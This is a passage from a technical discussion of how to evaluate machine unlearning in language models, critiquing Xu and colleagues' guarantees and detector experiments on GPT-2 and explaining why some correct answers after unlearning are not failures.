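where $\alpha$ is the retained share of the text and $\gamma$ is a probability that no word of $u$ may fall below in either context. Many words are very unlikely after the wrong sentence. If $\gamma$ is 0.001 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, keeping the gap below 0.1 requires $I$ to be about 0.0000000003. A useful model is unlikely to get that close to zero, since it should predict different words after different sentences. Even a model that never saw $u$ would do so.

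Also, the theorem compares one passage's scores in two contexts, while the claim compares forgotten text with unseen text.

For large, varied collections of text, Xu and colleagues recommend a version that averages the predictions over all positions before comparing them. Its guarantee is weaker because it covers only the average probability of individual words. Suppose the forgotten text is "Ron saw Hermione thank Harry" and the retained text is "Snape saw Harry thank Hermione". Nothing comes before the first word, so the model's prediction for it is the same in both cases. A model that had memorised both texts perfectly would predict the same four remaining words for each, in a different order. Its average word probabilities would be the same for both texts, so the loss would be zero even though the model had forgotten nothing.

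In their main detector experiment, Xu and colleagues ran one detector published in 2023 on three versions of GPT-2 Large: one fine-tuned on all the text, one fine-tuned only on the retained text, and one that had unlearned the rest. The detector gave similar results for the last two. This is good evidence about that detector, but a claim about "any" test must also hold for tests that look for unusually low confidence.

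Another of their experiments suggests that such a test could work. After GPT-2 unlearned sentences about Hermione from one Harry Potter book, it predicted the next word correctly 16.2% of the time on those sentences, compared with 36.3% on excerpts from another book in the series that wasn't in the fine-tuning data. Although the two sets of text may differ in difficulty, and accuracy isn't the same as confidence, the forgotten text seems to stand out because the model predicts it so poorly.

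Confidence tests also leave out most of what the other detectors cover, because they only check whether a particular text was in the training data. A model could pass them and still explain who Hermione is, or relearn the rest of the removed material after a little retraining.

### When a correct answer isn't a failure

Xu and colleagues give an example that has no close equivalent in images. A model has trained on a *New York Times* article and a *Washington Post* article about the same event, but its developer only has the right to use the *Post* article. After unlearning the *Times* article, the model should still know what happened, because the *Post* reported it too. A sentence copied from the *Times* would therefore be a sign of failure, but a correct answer about the event would not.

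A model can also work out a fact that none of its remaining training text states. One COVID-19 question in Suslik and colleagues' test asks which subgenus SARS-CoV-2 belongs to: Sarbecovirus, Merbecovirus, Embecovirus or Nobecovirus. Someone who knew nothing about the pandemic could guess the answer from the letters "Sar". For questions like this, the 25% accuracy expected from random guessing is too low a target, and a model that reached it may have lost more than the concept.

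As with images, the erased model should be compared with a model never trained on the material, such as the version of GPT-2 fine-tuned only on the retained text. If the two answer about as many questions correctly, the erased model's correct answers are little evidence that the erasure failed.

This defence works only when the aim is to remove the influence of particular data. A developer who wants a model to stop explaining how to make a poison has to prevent that explanation even if the model can work it out entirely from chemistry it was supposed to keep.
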